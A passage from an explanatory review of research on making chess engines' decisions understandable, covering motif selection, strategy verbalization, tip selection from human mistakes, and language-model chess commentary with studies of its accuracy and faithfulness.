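| Fable 5 | 3.1 → 29.6 | 15.9 → 31.4 | 35.5 → 24.1 | 26.9 → 32.7 |
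| Opus 5 | 4.9 → 29.1 | 19.0 → 30.1 | 42.5 → 48.3 | 30.0 → 32.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 → 25.4 | 18.1 → 30.3 | 37.1 → 49.7 | 29.7 → 31.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 → 23.3 | 14.1 → 29.9 | 35.9 → 50.6 | 23.1 → 33.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9 → 21.6 | 14.1 → 27.4 | 41.5 → 52.8 | 25.3 → 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3 → 21.4 | 5.1 → 14.9 | 13.0 → 35.2 | 8.6 → 29.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 → 20.5 | 24.5 → 30.0 | 39.3 → 50.2 | 27.5 → 32.9 |
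| Qwen3.5 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 10.9 → 26.4 | 37.8 → 40.1 | 20.4 → 23.3 |

BinProp raised the score in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The exception is Fable 5 in draughts, where direct prompting did better. DeepSeek's gain in chess is small enough to be due to chance. Scores from different games aren't comparable, because the researchers had to choose the positions differently for each.

When asked directly, even the strongest models mostly described the boards they were shown. For one position, Fable 5 proposed that White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5. That was true of the boards it had seen, but also of every similar board it should have excluded, so the proposal scored zero. These models' Go motifs had the same fault, and one just checked for three black stones in a fixed place. BinProp's Go motifs instead cover ideas such as territory and groups of stones close to capture.

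For AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, BinProp found three motifs that hold after the move but not after KataGo's three best alternatives. But the published example follows only one eight-ply continuation from each move, so the motifs might not hold in other continuations.

The scores are low in absolute terms. A program that tossed a coin for each of the 24 positions would average about 35 percent, more than any model achieved in chess. The comparison isn't quite fair to BinProp, because the positions in a test resemble each other, so an irrelevant motif usually gives the same answer on all of them and scores zero. Still, an average of 29.6 percent means many of the selected motifs fail on at least one of the three groups.

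When Press and Golubev used the answers to pick the best motif for each position from all eight models' selections, the average rose to 66 percent. Using the answers inflates that figure, but the result suggests that BinProp often fails to select its best motif.

### What a high score means

Press and Golubev also checked whether motifs with high scores contain real chess knowledge. They drew random sets of ten motifs, turned each set into a simple evaluator by giving every motif a weight, and had the evaluator choose between continuations of a better and a worse move. Sets with higher generalization scores agreed with Stockfish more often (ρ = 0.66).

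A motif can be accurate without being informative. A program that returned true whenever Stockfish's score was above +0.75 would get a perfect generalization score and explain nothing. Motifs in BinProp can't call an engine, but some are close to small evaluation functions. One of Opus 5's best motifs adds up mobility, space, central control, passed pawns and several other features, and is true if the player to move comes out ahead. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas. The written explanation can still be specific, because it names the facts that applied on the board, but the score measures only the program.

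The score also does not show that the motif led the engine to choose the move. BinProp uses only Stockfish's moves and evaluations, whereas the work on concept vectors examined the inside of AlphaZero's network. A motif is what *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* calls a justification, because it shows why a decision is good but not how the program reached it. A student can learn from a justification if it also holds in other positions, but the generalization score tests this only on continuations of the same game.

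### What fifteen masters preferred

Fifteen titled players, most of them FIDE Masters, compared explanations from BinProp and from direct prompting. Each question showed two positions and two explanations by the same language model, and the players were not told which method had produced each explanation. They chose the one that better explained why a position favored White or Black.

The masters preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9 percent of 232 choices. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so they may have had no preference. Ten of the 15 masters chose BinProp more often than the alternative. On questions where all the masters agreed, the figure rises to 74.6 percent, but this covers only 71 choices, and the interval still includes 50 percent.

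The masters often disagreed. Two who judged the same question made the same choice 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The evidence that they prefer explanations with higher generalization scores is slightly stronger. On questions with at least 75 percent agreement, they chose the higher-scoring explanation 68.4 percent of the time, with an interval from 51.4 to 84.0 percent.

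Masters can usually see for themselves why a position is better, so their preferences don't show what a club player would understand. The study also didn't ask anyone to find a move, and nobody has yet shown that players improve by reading BinProp's explanations.

### Making the comparison by hand

A player can use this method without the software. They first play out the engine's move and their own move until both lines reach a quiet position, and write down the differences. They then go back to their last move in the engine's line, replace it with one that loses the advantage, and add the opponent's best reply. Finally, they cross out every difference that is still there.

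Suppose the list contains two differences, a black pawn on d6 and a black bishop shut in behind its own pawns. If the weaker move frees the bishop but leaves the pawn on d6, the shut-in bishop is more likely to be the reason for the stronger move. The player then knows to aim to keep the bishop shut in, but still needs a plan for doing so when Black chooses a different reply.

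## Turning an engine's plan into instructions a player can carry out

A student who knows why a move is good can still go wrong one move later, when the opponent gives a reply that the explanation didn't mention. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle from a children's chess book. White's queen can capture a knight on d5, which Black's queen protects from d7. If Black's queen recaptures, White's knight goes to c7, where it gives check and attacks the queen. White wins the queen back on the next move and ends up a knight ahead.

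An engine's first choice, the capture on d5, is only part of this plan. A student who plays it without having seen the knight move that follows has given up a queen for a knight. Telling the student that the puzzle's theme is a fork, an attack on two pieces at once, isn't enough either. In the starting position Black's queen and knight both guard c7, so Black can immediately capture a knight that moves there. The capture on d5 removes Black's knight and, if Black's queen recaptures, draws the queen away from guarding c7. Black doesn't have to recapture, though, and a student who knows only the fork may not know what to do then.

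Cui and colleagues call describing such a plan "strategy verbalization." Unlike commentary, which covers moves the players have made, a strategy has to cover positions that may never arise. A complete strategy gives a move for every possible position, which is far too much to write down. A useful description therefore has to be short but still lead the player to the engine's move in the positions that matter.

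### From a tree of replies to a paragraph

Each puzzle in the study has a fixed number of plies, and the solver, who has to find the moves, makes the first and the last. Cui and colleagues first build a tree of moves. On the solver's turns, they keep only the best move according to Stockfish 16. On the opponent's turns, they keep Stockfish's top three replies, so that the tree stays small. A three-ply puzzle therefore needs a tree of 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 moves, and a five-ply puzzle needs 25.

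In the knight puzzle, the tree begins with the capture on d5 and continues like this:

| Black's reply | White's next move |
|---|---|
| Queen takes queen | Knight to c7, with check |
| Pawn to e6 | Queen takes queen on d7, with check |
| Rook to d8 | Queen takes queen on d7, with check |

A language model then receives the position and the tree as structured data, with instructions to describe the tree briefly so that another player could follow it. For comparison, the researchers also had models write descriptions from the themes Lichess lists for a puzzle, such as "fork", with and without the tree. In some versions, the model criticized and revised its own description up to three times.

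### Scoring a description by the reply handled worst

Cui and colleagues judge a description by how well someone plays when using it, because a description can read well and still leave out the opponent's reply that causes trouble.

A tic-tac-toe example shows why testing a rule against one line of play is not enough. Suppose the second player always wins if possible, otherwise blocks, and otherwise takes the center, a corner or a side, in that order. This rule secures a draw against an opponent who starts in the center. But if the opponent starts in a corner and then takes the opposite corner, the second player follows the rule and takes a third corner. The opponent blocks by taking the last corner, which creates two threats, and wins on the next move.

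The chess test checks for failures of this kind. After the solver's first move, a program tries up to three replies and asks the solver to respond to each. Stockfish scores the resulting positions, and the test continues only from the one that is worst for the solver. The scores are Lichess win percentages written as fractions. If the responses lead to positions worth 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40, the test continues from the 0.40 position, whereas a test on the main line alone might have recorded 0.90. The solver's result is the score of the final position.

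Following only the worst branch reduces the number of answers the solver must give in a five-ply puzzle from 13 to seven. But the solver's biggest mistake may come later in a branch that looked fine at first, so the true worst-case score can be lower than the reported one. The three replies are also the ones an engine would choose, and a player rated 1200 might benefit more from preparing for the replies that a model of human play predicts.

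### Results with language models as solvers

The first experiment used 100 Lichess puzzles and two OpenAI models from 2025, the smaller gpt-oss-120b and o3, which had won a chess tournament for language models. Each played the puzzles five times under each condition. The descriptions in this table are all by o3:

| What the solver received | Score of o3 | Score of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
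| Theme keywords | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description based on the themes | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Description based on the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same description after revision | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Optimal play | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The description of the tree closed three quarters of the gap between o3's unaided play and optimal play, while the theme keywords made no clear difference. The weaker model gained something from the keywords but much more from the tree description. Stronger models have come out since, so the unaided scores are probably out of date.

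Adding the themes to the tree didn't help o3 either (0.793 against 0.813). The models mostly added the themes to a list of moves, when they could have used them to shorten the list. With only the themes, a model has to find the moves itself and may get them wrong. In one puzzle, a rook on d6 gives check and Black's only legal capture is to take it with the king, but both models recommended a capture with the queen.

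Revision helped only when the model could recognize its own mistakes. In the same puzzle, o3 mistook the rook on d6 for a knight in its first description of the tree. Its revision corrected this but put one of Black's rooks on the wrong square. The revision by gpt-oss-120b was much worse, describing the game as lost for Black when Black could win by taking the rook. Across all the puzzles, revising gpt-oss-120b's descriptions lowered o3's score from 0.795 to 0.678.

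The raw tree gives every move exactly, but it grows quickly as replies are added. With six replies per turn, some trees no longer fit into o3's input. The descriptions grow more slowly: in the rook puzzle, going from one reply to five raised the number of moves in the tree from 3 to 11, but only about doubled the length of the text. The descriptions stay shorter partly because they leave out unnecessary narration, but in longer puzzles the models sometimes left out whole branches.

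Even a player who is given the exact moves may not play well. Cui and colleagues repeated the test on 50 positions from xiangqi, or Chinese chess, which o3 plays badly. o3 scored 0.083 alone, 0.388 with a description and 0.453 with the tree, far below the optimal 0.651. A solver that looked up each move in the tree would have scored close to the optimum. They suspect that o3 uses the tree as a hint and still relies on its own judgment. A weak human player may do the same with written instructions.

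### Thirty students with a book and a model's description

Cui and colleagues then recruited 30 university students and gave them 30 puzzles from Murray Chandler's *Chess Tactics for Kids*. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with o3's unrevised description of the tree. They rotated the puzzles between the conditions so that no condition had easier puzzles than the others. The text stayed on the screen while students worked, so the study measures whether they could follow it rather than what they learned from it.

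The students gave a move for every position in the tree where it was the solver's turn, and the researchers worked out the scores afterwards. If a student's move on the worst branch differed from the engine's, they stopped scoring there. They applied the same rule to o3. Optimal play would have scored 0.722.

| Solver | Three replies: no help | Book | Model | Main line only: no help | Book | Model |
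|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| Rated up to 800 | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.528 | 0.556 |
| Rated 801 to 1300 | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.550 | 0.459 | 0.584 | 0.641 |
| Rated 1301 to 2000 | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.581 | 0.569 | 0.663 | 0.657 |
| o3 | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped. The students did best with the model's description on the main line, but with the book's solution when the test included other replies. Between the two tests, their scores fell by 0.091 with the model's description and by 0.042 with the book's solution. This is surprising because the model was given the same tree that the researchers used for testing, with the right answer to each reply, while Chandler wrote the book's solutions for a general reader.

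However, the students' scores vary a lot, with standard deviations of about 0.13. If these describe the differences between students, the gains over playing without help are more than two standard errors, so they are probably real. The gap of 0.018 between the book and the model is about half a standard error and could easily be chance, as could the gap of 0.031 in the other direction on the main line. Every student worked under all three conditions, so comparing each student's own scores would be more precise, but Cui and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations.

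The rating groups are even smaller, because only 25 students reported a rating. On the harder test, which included several replies, the book did better than the model's description in all three groups. On the main line, the model's description did better in the two lower-rated groups and about as well as the book in the highest. The highest-rated group gained the least from either text on the harder test, perhaps because those students already found more of the moves on their own.

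The solver o3 did better with the model's description in both tests. If the students' slight preference for the book is real, a developer who tests descriptions only on language models could choose the wrong ones for people.

### What the instruction has to contain

The two texts for the knight puzzle suggest why a short solution can be more useful when the opponent plays a move it doesn't mention. The book calls the capture on d5 a temporary sacrifice that wins a piece, and explains that White regains the queen with a knight fork if Black recaptures. It doesn't mention any other reply, but a student who understands that the sacrifice is temporary can probably see that White should take Black's queen if it stays on d7.

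The model's description covers all three replies but has errors. It calls the knight on d5 a pawn. It also puts White a full queen ahead if Black plays the pawn to e6 or the rook to d8, but after the rook move Black recaptures on d7, so White has gained only the knight. The description presents the pawn move as a defense of Black's queen without mentioning that the pawn attacks White's queen. One participant noticed that some descriptions contained false statements, and a student who trusts such a description may reject the right move because the description doesn't match the board.

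A version combining the strengths of both might read: "Take the knight on d5 with your queen. If Black's queen takes yours, move your knight to c7. This gives check and attacks the queen, which you can take next move. If Black leaves the queen on d7, take it. You should end up a knight ahead."

These instructions describe Black's replies by what happens to the queen, so one sentence covers the pawn move, the rook move and others that aren't in the tree. The last sentence lets the student check the result. If Black's queen moves away from d7 without taking anything, none of the instructions applies, but the student can see that White has already won the knight and only has to keep it.

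The rook puzzle allows even more compression. o3's longest description covers five white replies after Black's king takes the rook on d6. In four of them, Black captures the piece White just moved, so the whole tree fits into two sentences: "Take the rook, then capture whatever White moves next. But if the bishop takes on c6, take the queen on b7 instead."

A writer can find such rules by grouping the replies in the tree that need the same response. A reply needs its own sentence if the general rule would give the wrong move. The bishop capture is the reply a student would most likely answer incorrectly without help.

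### Choosing a single tip from people's mistakes

A player with little time to read may have room for only one sentence. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that *Management Science* printed in 2026, tested how to choose it. They didn't use chess but a computer game in which the player runs a kitchen and has to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, and the workers differ in speed:

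| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 step | 4 steps | 6 steps |
| Sous-chef | 2 steps | 8 steps | 2 steps |
| Server | 3 steps | 12 steps | 1 step |

As in chess, a decision that looks good now can cause trouble later. A server who starts cooking, for instance, won't be free to plate for a long time. But there is no opponent, and the same assignments always take the same time, so a fixed rule works better than it would in chess.

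The researchers first recorded how people played without advice. They also trained a program to play well and to estimate Q, the result of taking a given action and playing optimally from then on. Each candidate tip has the form "in this situation, do that". To score a tip, their algorithm goes through the recorded games and changes the decisions to which the tip applies:

gain = average over games of the sum of (Q of the tip's action − Q of the player's action).

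If a tip would change two decisions in a game, and the first change saves three steps while the second adds one, the tip's gain in that game is two steps. The algorithm discards tips that rarely apply or that conflict with the program's play more than half the time. It then merges similar tips, so separate rules about the first and second burger become "server should cook twice".

This method selects for large mistakes rather than frequent ones. But it has the same weakness as an engine's first choice, because Q assumes perfect play after the tip. The method also assumes that following the tip won't lead people into new situations. Only an experiment could show whether the tips work for people who have to play the rest of the game themselves.

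### Whether people followed the tips, and what they gained

Bastani and colleagues compared four groups of paid online participants. The first group received no tip, the second received the algorithm's tip, and the third received the tip that earlier players had voted most useful. The fourth received a tip from a simpler method, which imitates the optimal player's most frequent actions, even when they matter little.

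In the first version of the game, 1,317 people played three rounds with all three workers. In the second, 1,011 people played two such rounds and then four without the chef. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri's *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* gives the average number of steps in the last round:

| Source of the tip | Tip with all workers | Steps | Tip without the chef | Steps |
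|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | – | 23.86 | – | 37.82 |
| Algorithm | Chef should never plate | 22.99 | Server should cook twice | 37.14 |
| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.06 | Server should cook once | 37.62 |
| Simpler method | Chef should chop once | 24.04 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 |
| Optimal play | – | 20 | – | 34 |

The algorithm's tip was the best in both versions. (For the first version, the main paper gives 22.5 steps instead of 22.99.) The average gain was small, about 0.7 steps without the chef, although the algorithm had predicted 2.3. The tip made a bigger difference to the number of people who found the best solution. In the last round, 19 percent of those who received it played optimally, compared with less than 1 percent in every other group.

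The other tips failed for different reasons. "Strategically leave some workers idle" is good advice but leaves out which workers and when. "Server should cook once" is specific but wrong, since the server has to cook twice to reach 34 steps. Even the best of the earlier players voted for it, so people who play well can't always name the rule that would help others most. "Sous-chef should plate twice" is part of the optimal plan, yet people who received it did worse than those who received no tip. It applies at the end of the game, when it is too late to fix the slow cooking that causes the delay.

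The algorithm's tip to have the slowest cook do half the cooking seems wrong, especially after two rounds in which the server should never cook. The preprint *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021) classified 33 percent of participants' responses to this tip as negative, against 17 percent for the tip from earlier players. One participant ignored the algorithm's tip at first, tried it after running into trouble and did better. The share of people who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds, but stayed below the share who followed the earlier players' tip.

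Players who received the algorithm's tip also adopted other parts of the optimal plan. For example, they more often had the server chop exactly once, which no tip had mentioned. When the server does half the cooking, the sous-chef has time for other work, so the tip enabled players to find the rest of the plan. Players who received the simpler method's tip followed it but discovered little else.

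In a follow-up with 1,496 people, Bastani and colleagues tried to get participants to follow the tip sooner. Paying them to follow it for two rounds raised the share who still did so in the last round by 18 percent, but they finished only 0.4 steps faster. Telling them that most of the best players followed the tip raised that share by 8 percent and didn't clearly improve speed. People can evidently carry out the recommended action without knowing how to fit it into the rest of the plan. In a much smaller test, with 90 people, labeling the tip as coming from an AI made no difference.

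All these results come from people who completed the study and met its requirements. Of the 1,965 who started the version without the chef, only about half did both. If a confusing tip made some people give up, the comparison between the groups would be less reliable. The tip stayed on the screen until the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would remember it.

### Finding a tip in your own games

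A chess player can choose a tip in roughly the same way. After reviewing 20 games, they can group their mistakes by the rule that would have prevented them and add up the loss in win percentage for each rule. Suppose "develop the knights before the queen" would have saved 1 percentage point on each of ten occasions, while "before attacking, check whether your own king is safe" would have saved 15 points on each of three. The second rule is the better tip, even though it applies less often, because it would have saved 45 points in total and the first only 10.

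The player should also look for positions where the rule would have recommended a worse move, and subtract those losses. A rule about king safety that prevents three disasters but stops five good attacks may not be worth following. If the bad cases have something in common, such as queens being off the board, making an exception for them can make the rule useful again.

One tip at a time is probably enough. In their pilot studies, Bastani and colleagues found that participants couldn't put combinations of tips into practice, even when the combination was part of the optimal plan. Players also need several games to judge a tip, since people in the kitchen experiment often did badly with a good one at first. A tip is too general for a specific position that the player expects to meet again, such as a favorite opening line, so it is worth writing out the opponent's replies and the response to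 each.

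## Writing commentary with language models and checking that it is true

A player reviewing a whole game may want comments on dozens of moves, more than most coaches have time to write. A language model can write them in seconds, but even a fluent comment may be wrong about where the pieces are. To prevent such errors, researchers have given their models more and more information from engines, at first a few facts about each move and now the engine's internal activations.

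### Learning from forum comments

For *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (2018), Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues collected 298,008 moves with comments from 11,578 games on GameKnot, a website where players annotate their own games. They sorted the comments into overlapping categories. About 31 percent of the sentences describe the move, about 31 percent give the reason or plan behind it, and 8 percent judge its quality.

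Their network receives a list of facts: which piece moved and where, whether it captured something or gave check, which pieces attack it and which it attacks, and Stockfish's scores before and after the move. The researchers trained it only on descriptions, verdicts and comparisons, because they thought the other kinds of comment varied too much for a model to reproduce. Their system therefore left out the reasons for moves, which students probably need most.

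*Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* scored its output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-written one. The best descriptions scored only 1.85 out of 100, but this is little evidence of whether they were true, since two correct comments on a move may have hardly any words in common. Human judges rated the descriptions about as correct and fluent as the forum's own comments, but that is a modest standard. The paper's appendix includes forum comments such as "This is not the best move", and a model trained on such verdicts learns to write them.

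*Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019) added a neural engine and tried to cover plans as well. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then separated the chess judgment from the writing. It used 373,919 forum comments and extracted tags from each, including its verdict on the move and any better move it suggested. The language model BART learned to write the comment from the board, the move and the tags. For a new game, the engine Leela supplies the verdict and the suggested move, so the model can pass on far better judgments than those of the amateurs whose comments it was trained on. But the tags contain no reasons, and the model has to make up anything it adds to them.

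Crowdworkers preferred these comments to those of the 2018 system at least 72 percent of the time, but to those of the same model without tags only 54 to 59 percent of the time. For descriptions of moves, they preferred the full system to a version that saw neither the board nor the move only 55 percent of the time, so readers' preferences are evidently a poor test of whether a comment is true.

### Giving the model an engine's concepts

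In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) tried to supply the missing reasons with linear probes like those used earlier on AlphaZero. They used Stockfish 8's rules to score 200,000 positions on features such as king safety and passed pawns. For each feature, they trained a classifier to tell the top 5 percent of positions from the bottom 5 percent, using the activations in Leela's network. Each classifier then scores its feature before and after a move, and the features that change most become the suggested topics for the comment.

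OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the comment without further training. It receives the position, the move, an engine's evaluation, the suggested topics and a list of every attack on an enemy piece. The list is meant to stop GPT-4o from mentioning pieces that don't exist.

Five players with an average Chess.com rating of 1776 rated comments on 50 moves from GameKnot. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o alone scored 0.36 for correctness. Adding the engine's evaluation raised this to 0.43, and adding the concepts raised it to 0.60, about the same as the forum comments (0.62). The 2018 system scored 0.63, but its comments averaged nine words and contained little that could be wrong. It scored 0.15 for completeness, compared with 0.59 for the version with concepts.

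The raters also recorded what was wrong with GPT-4o's comments:

| Type of error | GPT-4o alone | With evaluation | With evaluation and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal move or missing piece | 46% | 28% | 20% |
| Misjudged immediate advantage | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Misjudged long-term advantage | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Wrong verdict on the move or position | 32% | 30% | 34% |

The extra information reduced simple errors but not errors of judgment. A concept score can show that White's king has become less safe, but the model still has to weigh this against the pawn White has just won.

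### Models that choose the move and explain it

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, which recommends a move, gives a main line and explains both, whereas GPT-4o was commenting on moves that other people had played. QUEEN joins a small language model to a Leela network through added layers that give the language model access to the activations from every stage of Leela's processing.

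The researchers first trained these connecting layers on questions that a program can answer, such as which pieces stand on the g-file or which would attack d5 after a given sequence of moves. The model then learned the format of an explanation from about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

QUEEN then went through seven rounds of further training. In each round, it proposed three moves and explained the positions they led to. A second language model merged these explanations into one for the original position. The researchers found the first move where the main line of this new explanation differed from that of QUEEN's earlier one, and discarded the new explanation if Stockfish rated its move lower. They trained QUEEN on the explanations that remained.

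QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess blitz scale, where the median grandmaster is at 2730. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201. The models' ratings are estimates from only 32 games each. In 1,000 ordinary positions, QUEEN's first move avoided a mistake (a loss of at least 10 percentage points of expected score) 97.1 percent of the time, but its whole main line was free of mistakes only 66.6 percent of the time.

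QUEEN's prose improved much less than its play. GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations from 1 to 5 for the correct use of chess ideas, and gave QUEEN 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and itself 3.61. Sol may favor its own writing, but that doesn't explain Gemini's higher grade. The paper's conclusion describes the prose as comparable to that of frontier models, which these grades don't support. A likely cause of the smaller improvement is that Stockfish checks the moves during training, but nothing checks statements such as "the knight has a strong outpost". Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that false statements about motifs can pass from one round to the next.

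S I, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, tested whether a direct connection to the engine works better than a written report. Their model, LLAMIA, can query Leela about the current position or one that a candidate move would produce. Each answer contains Leela's top moves and evaluations as text, plus 32 tokens computed from its activations. A token is the unit of input that a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. For comparison, the researchers trained a second version the same way but without the 32 tokens.

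With the tokens, LLAMIA scored 0.75 for commentary on whole games, compared with 0.40 for the version that received only text. Its comments on single moves also resembled human ones more closely. The researchers trained both versions with rewards based on the same measures they used for evaluation, so the high scores partly reflect that training. The gap between the versions is more meaningful because both were trained this way. Shuffling the tokens removed most of the advantage, so the information in them must matter.

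Twelve players rated at least 1700 preferred LLAMIA's commentary to that of a text-only version in 72 percent of 180 comparisons. LLAMIA scored 1.7 points higher for insight and 1.1 points higher for accuracy. S I and colleagues call the accuracy of the two versions comparable, but a gap of 1.1 points looks substantial next to 1.7. LLAMIA often tried a hypothetical move and compared Leela's outputs before commenting, while the text-only version usually adopted Leela's top move. This may explain LLAMIA's greater insight, because a good reason for a move usually depends on what the alternative would have led to.

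### How comments go wrong

Kim and colleagues show how several systems commented on the same move, Black's queen to d3. When given an engine's evaluation, GPT-4o wrote that the queen threatens to capture a rook on f1 with check, a claim the researchers mark as false. GPT-4o alone wrote that the queen was "targeting several critical squares and creating threats", which could be said of almost any active queen move. The 2018 system said only that the queen moved to a safe square. When given concepts, GPT-4o wrote that the queen supports the advance of Black's passed pawn on c3, which a student can at least check on the board.

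QUEEN's commentary also contains false claims about the board, even though the model was trained on board questions. One published explanation describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The same explanation describes one line as giving Black "a modest positional edge of approximately 0.32 pawns". Lichess's formula converts 0.32 pawns to an expected score of 53 percent, so a club player could ignore that edge.

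The search alone can produce a difference of 0.2 pawns, as llama47's example of the promoted pawn showed. A change of 0.1 to 0.3 pawns may therefore not reflect anything on the board, and a model that receives the scores before and after every move may invent a reason for it.

The opposite problem is commentary that leaves out a quiet winning move. An engine's score already assumes that the best move will follow, so it barely changes when someone plays that move. In the rook ending from the Java tutorial, Black has a forced mate both before and after moving the king to g3. The move works because it takes two empty squares away from White's king, but the 2018 system's inputs don't include those squares.

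### Scoring commentary by type

A single grade for a comment can hide these differences. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GameCommBench*, collected human commentary on chess, Go, soccer, basketball and the video game League of Legends. The chess and Go parts cover about 5,000 moves. Their scoring method splits each comment into small pieces, sorts these into description, analysis and background, and applies two measures to each type:

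| Type | Measure | Average of six models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Share of described events that match the human commentary | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Description | Share of events in the human commentary that the model covers | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Analysis | Share of statements and logical links that hold in the game | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Analysis | Length of the longest valid chain of reasoning, relative to the best model's | 0.20 | 0.32 |
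| Background | Share of claims that are factually correct | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Background | Share of claims that are relevant | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The figures cover all five games. The first measure needs care in chess, because it counts a true statement as unsupported if the human commentator didn't mention it.

To see how analysis is scored, suppose a comment says that White's bishop attacks h7, so Black's king is in danger, so White should bring up the queen. The comment has five parts, made up of three statements and the two links between them. A link counts only if the statements at both ends hold, so if Black's king is in fact safe, the second statement and both links fail. The other two statements still count, which gives a score of two out of five, or 0.40. Human commentators scored 0.78 for analysis but only 0.28 for the length of their reasoning, so good analysis can be short.

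The models used little or no reasoning before they answered. At the maximum reasoning setting, the share of valid analysis in chess and Go rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.25 to 0.36 for GPT-5.4, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

GameCommBench also uses a language model to make its judgments, without consulting a chess engine. Human annotators agreed with the model's verdicts on logical links only 81 percent of the time, the lowest figure for any step they checked. The benchmark can therefore roughly compare commentators, but a player who wants to know whether a particular comment is true needs a stricter check.

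### Does the explanation match the choice?

Zheng and colleagues call their measure "faithfulness", but it tests whether the analysis of the game is valid. An explanation can be true even if the model chose the move for some other reason. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) maps 84 chess studies published since 2023 and treats an explanation's correctness and its faithfulness to the reasoning as separate things to evaluate. It reports that researchers have studied explanation much less than position evaluation and move choice.

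In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini choose a move in each of 200 Lichess endgame puzzles and explain it. To test the connection between explanations and moves, Parfenova removed the move from each explanation and asked a model to identify which move it described. An explanation that gives the real reasons for a move should help the model identify it.

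When GPT-4.1-mini itself did the guessing, it recovered its own move 38 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the style of explanation. It found the correct solution only 6 to 9 percent of the time. To see how much the text contributed, Parfenova gave two other models different versions of it on 50 of the puzzles:

| What the model received | Llama recovered the explained move | Qwen recovered the explained move |
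|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation without the moves | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The full explanation helped mostly because it named the move. With the moves removed, the text helped so little that the gain could be chance. Unreadable answers count as failures, which lowers every figure in the table. They made up 12 to 17 percent of answers with the full explanation and about half or more in the other rows.

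In another test, a third model ranked every legal move by its estimated chance of being the best. For puzzles with short explanations, the model placed the correct move in its top three 42 percent of the time when given only the position. Adding a random explanation from another puzzle lowered this to 26 percent. The figure fell from 40 to 22 percent with explanations that included calculations, and from 36 to 30 percent with explanations written for teaching, though this last drop is less certain. An irrelevant chess explanation can therefore make a model less likely to rank the right move highly.

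Familiar chess terms in an explanation didn't guarantee that the move was correct either. In rook endings, the models recovered the explained move from 52 percent of explanations that mentioned a typical theme, compared with 40 percent of those that didn't. But the explained move was correct in only 9 percent of the explanations with a theme, compared with 14 percent of those without one.

GPT-4.1-mini is a weak chess player. Between 42 and 59 percent of its answers were legal moves, and at most 10 percent were correct, so these results can't simply be applied to a system like QUEEN. The random explanations also influenced a different model from the one that wrote them, so the results show that text can influence a choice, but not that GPT-4.1-mini's own explanations caused its choices.

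### Three standards for an explanation

A claim can meet one of the following standards and fail the others. All the examples come from the rook ending.

A short program can confirm that the comment "Black's king on g3 guards g2 and h2" is true of the position, because this follows from the rules of chess. "White has more pawns than Black" is also true, but it doesn't explain the king move.

The reason a comment gives can be **supported by the engine's analysis**. "The king move works because White's king can no longer escape" implies that the mate would fail if White's king could still reach an escape square. The engine supports the comment if the mate does fail in that case. For a student, this is the most important standard, because it separates the reason for the move from other true facts.

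"The model chose the king move because it saw that the squares were empty" is a claim about what caused the model's choice, and analyzing the position can't confirm it. Testing it requires changing something inside the model, or in the text it has already written, and seeing whether it chooses another move.

QUEEN writes its analysis before it names a move, so the text could influence the choice. Bhaskar and colleagues examined 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves and found that QUEEN disagreed with Leela's choice in 538 of them, which shows that it doesn't simply copy Leela's move and add an explanation. The written reasons still may not determine QUEEN's move, and the researchers report no experiment in which they altered the text to test this.

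A player who wants to learn from a comment doesn't need it to meet the third standard, since a true and well-supported reason is useful however the model arrived at it. The standard matters more to a developer, who can't use the stated reasons to predict which positions the model will get wrong if those reasons have nothing to do with its choices.

### Checking a comment claim by claim

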